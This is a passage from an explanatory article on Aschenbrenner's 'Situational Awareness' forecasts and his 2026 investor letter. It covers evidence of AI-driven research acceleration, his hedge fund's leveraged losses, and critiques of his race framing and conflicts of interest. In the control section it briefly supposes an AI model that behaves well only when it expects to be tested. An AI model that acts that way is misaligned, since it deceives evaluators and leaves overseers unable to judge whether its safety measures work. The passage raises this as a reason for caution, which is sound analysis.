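The bottom row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Cotra works upwards from it. Algorithmic progress is only one source of overall progress, so it must have more than doubled in speed if it caused the doubling. Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, so it must have sped up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because the easy ideas are now running out faster. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and she calls her figure very uncertain. Her figure matches what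 Anthropic's staff report, though people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to research that depends on judgement. It is also subject to Lewis's objection to all such indexes, that a point may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

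Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

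The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a more mundane explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's case that AI is the main cause now, so the objection remains unanswered for anyone who has not seen that evidence.

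OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicted unseen text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research arriving at once.

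A sevenfold change in loss also need not mean a sevenfold change in what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out everything models gain from reinforcement learning. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

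### The forecast in the 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner's updated forecast starts from METR's estimate. According to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026), he dated the letter 24 November 2026, and a stock analyst later posted the full text online.

| Slower schedule (2024) | Letter (November 2026) |
|---|---|
| 2026/27: work goes 1.5–2 times faster | Now: algorithms improve 2–3 times faster, and AI overall 1.5–2 times faster |
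| 2027/28: AI automates over 90% of research; progress at least 3 times faster | 2027: about three years' progress in one, with a range of two to six; superhuman automated researchers by the end of the year |
| 2028/29: progress at least 10 times faster, then superintelligence | 2028: superintelligence |

凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) reports, citing the letter, that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM), with hardware and algorithms each contributing half an OOM. If hardware keeps its pace and algorithms improve three times as fast, the year's total is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 OOMs, twice the usual amount.

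By the same calculation, three years' progress in 2027 would be 3 OOMs. Hardware would supply 0.5, so algorithms would have to supply 2.5, five times their usual rate. Six years' progress would require eleven times the usual rate. The original claim of ten years of algorithmic progress in one is therefore near the top of his range for 2027, and his median is about half that. He is now more confident about the dates than about the tenfold speed-up.

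He also predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He admits that he assumed this curve rather than fitting it to data. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, which is another reason to treat the curve with caution.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 (roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team). As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate, which Aschenbrenner also relies on, so their agreement with him adds little independent support. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to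 be a late gain from reinforcement learning, both forecasts lose much of their basis.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up hardware growth as well, starting in 2028. AI systems would design chips and help build chip factories, and robots would construct data centres. This would undo the slowdown he had predicted for the early 2030s. In 2024 he acknowledged that robots might take a few extra years, because companies would have to test them in the physical world and build the first ones by slower means. The measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI cover software, so they are not yet evidence that AI can build a power plant or a chip factory any faster.

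## How the phrase and its argument spread, and who objected

Aschenbrenner wrote the 2026 letter for investors in his hedge fund, but he had published the 2024 essays on a free website. Some of the first people to recommend the essays already knew him. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose grant programme had funded him at 17, linked to them that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, called the series "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". Aaronson described its subject as the next 5 to 10 years, which is one possible meaning of "decade" as Aschenbrenner loosely uses it.

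Press coverage followed within days. An Observer column of 15 June 2024, listed in the references of a copy of Aschenbrenner's Wikipedia article, ran under a headline saying the US "must make AI its next Manhattan Project". A week later Axios called the essays a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, but warned that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from the chatbots of the time.

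Fortune reported in October 2025 that technology founders and investors had urgently shared the essays, and that policymakers and national security officials had also passed them around. Ivanka Trump had praised them on social media. A former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI attributed the essays' reception to timing, saying he had told powerful people that America needed to beat China when they were already inclined to think so.

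Of the essays' ideas, a government AGI project spread furthest in Washington. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure such a programme, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essays brought it into the mainstream. This doesn't show that the commission acted because of him.

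### The title and the subtitle

"Situational awareness" already had other meanings. The New Atlantis explains it as a military and business term, and AI safety researchers use it for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Aschenbrenner's meaning is now familiar enough that people joke about it. After his fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, the investor Cliff Asness told The Free Press that the danger of betting too much was something to be "situationally aware" of. In November, according to 凤凰网, Elon Musk suggested renaming the fund to say it lacked situational awareness.

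Axios replaced the subtitle with a pair of dates, and later coverage mostly leaves it out. "The decade ahead" is an ordinary phrase. Google DeepMind's June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* uses it, but that alone is no reason to think the phrase came from Aschenbrenner.

### The fund

Aschenbrenner launched the fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time as the essays. Its early backers were former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, his investing partner Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Max Read noted in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts* (the title refers to the graphs in the essays) that the early publicity described a firm that would back startups. The fund instead mostly bought shares in listed companies. Aschenbrenner told one investor that AGI would affect the whole economy, so only the largest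 and most liquid markets would let him profit fully from it.

His investments followed the essays quite closely. He had argued that the labs would run short of chips and electricity, so he invested in chipmakers, data-centre companies and power producers. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reports that he also invested in Bitcoin miners, which already have the large electricity connections that data centres need. He also bet against software companies, expecting AI to destroy their business.

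The fund did very well for two years. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and 270% in the first five months of 2026, and held $45 billion at its peak. But Aschenbrenner was also borrowing heavily, with three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of the fund's own money, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

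An investor who has $1 and borrows $3 can buy $4 of shares. If the shares fall by 15%, the investor loses 60 cents of the original dollar, and a 25% fall wipes it out. In late July 2026 many of the shares Aschenbrenner owned fell by about 30%, while the software companies he had bet against rose by a similar amount. His lenders demanded more collateral, so he sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and bet that he would have to sell. The hedge fund Citadel bought most of his listed shares for over 10% less than their market price, and he used the money to repay his lenders. He kept his stake in Anthropic, which does not trade on an exchange, and this presumably limited his losses.

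The fund had about $10 billion left, 78% below its peak, but Aschenbrenner told investors it had lost 67% in July. The two figures may use different starting points.

Dina reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. It had gained so much in the first half that $100 invested at the start of January was worth about $540 at the end of June and $188.50 at the end of September. An investment of $100 made at the end of June was worth $35 by the end of September.

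The fund's returns are poor evidence for or against the forecast. The Free Press comes close to treating them as a verdict on it when it calls the fund a disaster but says Aschenbrenner was right that the AI revolution would come sooner than most people expected. He may well have been right about the pace, but shares in a memory-chip maker can soar because labs are buying a lot of memory, whether or not the labs ever build AGI. Some of his gains had even less to do with AGI. In early 2025 he held options on about $459 million of Intel shares, and Intel rose that summer after the US government and Nvidia each invested in the company.

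The loss came mainly from borrowing and from holding too few kinds of shares. An investor who owned the same shares without debt would have lost about 30% and could have kept holding them. One reason traders sold was doubt that the spending on data centres would pay off. If that doubt lasted for years, the labs might be unable to afford the clusters his forecast needs, but a two-week fall in prices is far too short to show that this would happen.

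Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended his bets against companies, and he is hiring a chief risk officer. But his forecasts have become bolder. In his November letter, he predicts that 80% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, will lose most of their value. Musk's second response was kinder than his first. He agreed that superintelligence and robots would far exceed everything humans do, but said that the timing of investments matters enormously when the path is so volatile. This is a fair criticism of the fund, but it applies less to the forecast, which could still be right despite the fund's bad July.

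### Old ideas and an interested author

Several people who worked with Aschenbrenner or knew the field told Fortune that his ideas were already common inside the labs. An AI governance expert called the series a big achievement in packaging them. *The AI guys meet national security*, an early critical review, says much of the series restates the old idea of a "technological singularity", a point at which technology starts to improve itself beyond human control.

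Aschenbrenner is open about much of this. He quotes Good's 1965 prediction and says he drew on San Francisco gossip. His own contribution was to connect the ideas and attach dates, which made them much easier to check. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and his former roommate, told Fortune that many researchers had felt the same way, but that Aschenbrenner was willing to "really bet on the exponential". The lack of originality matters mainly because agreement among hundreds of people in the same few companies counts for less than agreement among hundreds who reached a view separately.

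Aschenbrenner's financial interest is a more serious problem. Axios warned in June 2024 that he was not a disinterested party, and some AI safety researchers later felt he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. One former OpenAI researcher said people worried about existential risk "basically think he sold out".

Douglas sees the fund as Aschenbrenner backing his claims with his own money, and a spokesperson said that nearly all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in it. This is good evidence that he believes what he says. But he can also profit when other investors come to expect AGI, which could happen well before AGI exists or even if it never does. As he told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 podcast interview, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x."

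His financial interest is a reason to check his claims. The 2024 essays are fairly easy to check because most of their numbers come from public sources, but the letter is harder because some of its forecasts rest on his own assumptions. He wrote it to investors who had just lost 65% in a quarter, and in it he predicts enormous growth for Anthropic, where his stake has risen about 14.8-fold since early 2025.

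### A race that may feed itself

In his essay "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would give either the US or China a decisive economic and military advantage. Gideon Futerman thinks this way of talking is itself dangerous. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, written under the name Deogin (2024), he argues that the series is "performative", meaning that it helps to create the situation it claims to describe. If American officials come to believe they are in a race for survival, he argues, they will act accordingly, and China will see them doing it.

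Futerman draws on Nathan Sears, who studied how governments responded to existential threats in the 20th century. Sears argued that governments failed to deal with these threats properly because they treated them as matters of national security, when they could have treated them as dangers to all humanity. Futerman fears the same will happen with AI.

An obvious reply to Futerman is that China might compete anyway, in which case American silence would not prevent a race and might cause the United States to lose it. Aschenbrenner's claims about Chinese espionage and military advantage are also factual, and someone who thinks they are harmful still has to show that they are false. Futerman's argument is strongest where the facts are not yet settled, because each side's beliefs about the other can then determine what happens.

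Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the series in *The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions*, suspects that much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about decision theory, the study of how to make choices. To see why this could matter, suppose officials in Washington take China's plans as fixed. They will race whether or not China does, either to keep up or to gain a lead. If officials in Beijing reason the same way and watch what Washington does, both countries race, and both have less time to make AI safe than if they had held back. Whether holding back is wise depends on whether each can verify what the other is doing.

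The urgency of the race also depends on when AGI arrives. Kannegieter pointed out in 2024 that if AGI came ten years later, there would be no case for desperate measures, and governments would have another decade to work on safety and build trust with each other. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060. That forecast now looks far too late, given how much research labour AI already supplies at the leading labs. But his reasoning still holds, and anyone who expects AGI in the late 2030s has much less reason to race now.

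*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a partly AI-written assessment from mid-2026, rates three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one is his prediction that open-source models would fade. If anyone can download a model not far behind the best, guarding the best one gives America less of an advantage than he supposed.

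Aaronson told Fortune he was worried that people in Washington who want to speed up AI regardless of the consequences would use the essay, whatever Aschenbrenner himself believed. So far, the government has not followed Aschenbrenner's programme very closely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points to commercial deals and looser export controls, where he had expected tighter security. This is some evidence that his story has not been shaping events, although a government can adopt the language of a race without taking his advice on how to win it.

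### Control and adoption

Mowshowitz also wrote, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that Aschenbrenner is "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic" about controlling AI. He thanked Aschenbrenner for his courage but worried that the fund might make things worse. He warned that the mistake could cause "sign errors", where a policy intended to reduce the danger increases it. For instance, it may be safer for a careful country to build superintelligence first if people can learn to control it fairly quickly, but if they can't, helping that country go faster only makes the disaster happen sooner.

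Aschenbrenner calls control a solvable problem but says things could "very easily go off the rails" during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that failure could be catastrophic. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. This is a reasonable plan if the lead exists and the leader is willing to use it that way. But it also requires people to notice when their methods are failing, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites research on deceptive behaviour in AI as a reason to be less hopeful. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be tested could convince the leader that slowing down was unnecessary.

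Another objection is that a lab can build something long before most people use it. A commentator quoted in the newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* distinguishes between building AI and its widespread use, without mentioning Aschenbrenner. He thinks AI is advancing very fast at the frontier, but has some sympathy with economists who expect it to spread more slowly. He places most of them somewhere between the pessimism of the economist Daron Acemoglu and the assumptions of Silicon Valley.

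This doesn't weaken the 2024 forecast of AGI much, because the forecast didn't depend on widespread adoption. Mowshowitz even found Aschenbrenner's schedule for what follows AGI strangely slow.

Slow adoption is a bigger problem for the 2026 letter because it also predicts sales. Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, a further increase of about seven times. Anthropic's had reached $81 billion in October 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. One way he suggests of reaching $1 trillion is for 50,000 businesses to each spend $20 million a year on Claude. He made a simple extrapolation to $6.3 trillion for the two companies, then cut it to about $2 trillion to allow for slow adoption. He therefore takes the problem seriously, but even $1 trillion requires thousands of companies to change how they work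 within about a year. His revenue forecast could be badly wrong even if he is right about what AI can do in 2027.

### The Project so far

Aschenbrenner expected a secret government programme by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, he writes that no startup can handle superintelligence and imagines the final stage taking place in a SCIF, a secure room for classified work.

The arrangement in place in December 2026 is much looser. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration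 uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord's name makes it sound closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than it is. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies remain separate competitors.

Washington's advisers are not united behind a single crash programme either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper in which the research organisation RAND argues that nobody knows how the next phase will go, so the US should act now to keep its options open. RAND wants the government to be able to see what the most advanced systems can do and to have emergency plans ready. These preparations would be equally useful for something like the Project and for an agreement with other countries to slow down.

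Aschenbrenner's forecast still has up to two years left, and he expected the government to act only once its officials agreed that AGI was close, so the accord could turn out to be an early step. His prediction of "some form of government AGI project" is broad, but a system of voluntary audits should not count, because he described a programme in which the government takes charge of building AGI. For the forecast to come true by the end of 2028, Washington would need at least some direct say over who trains the most powerful models and where.
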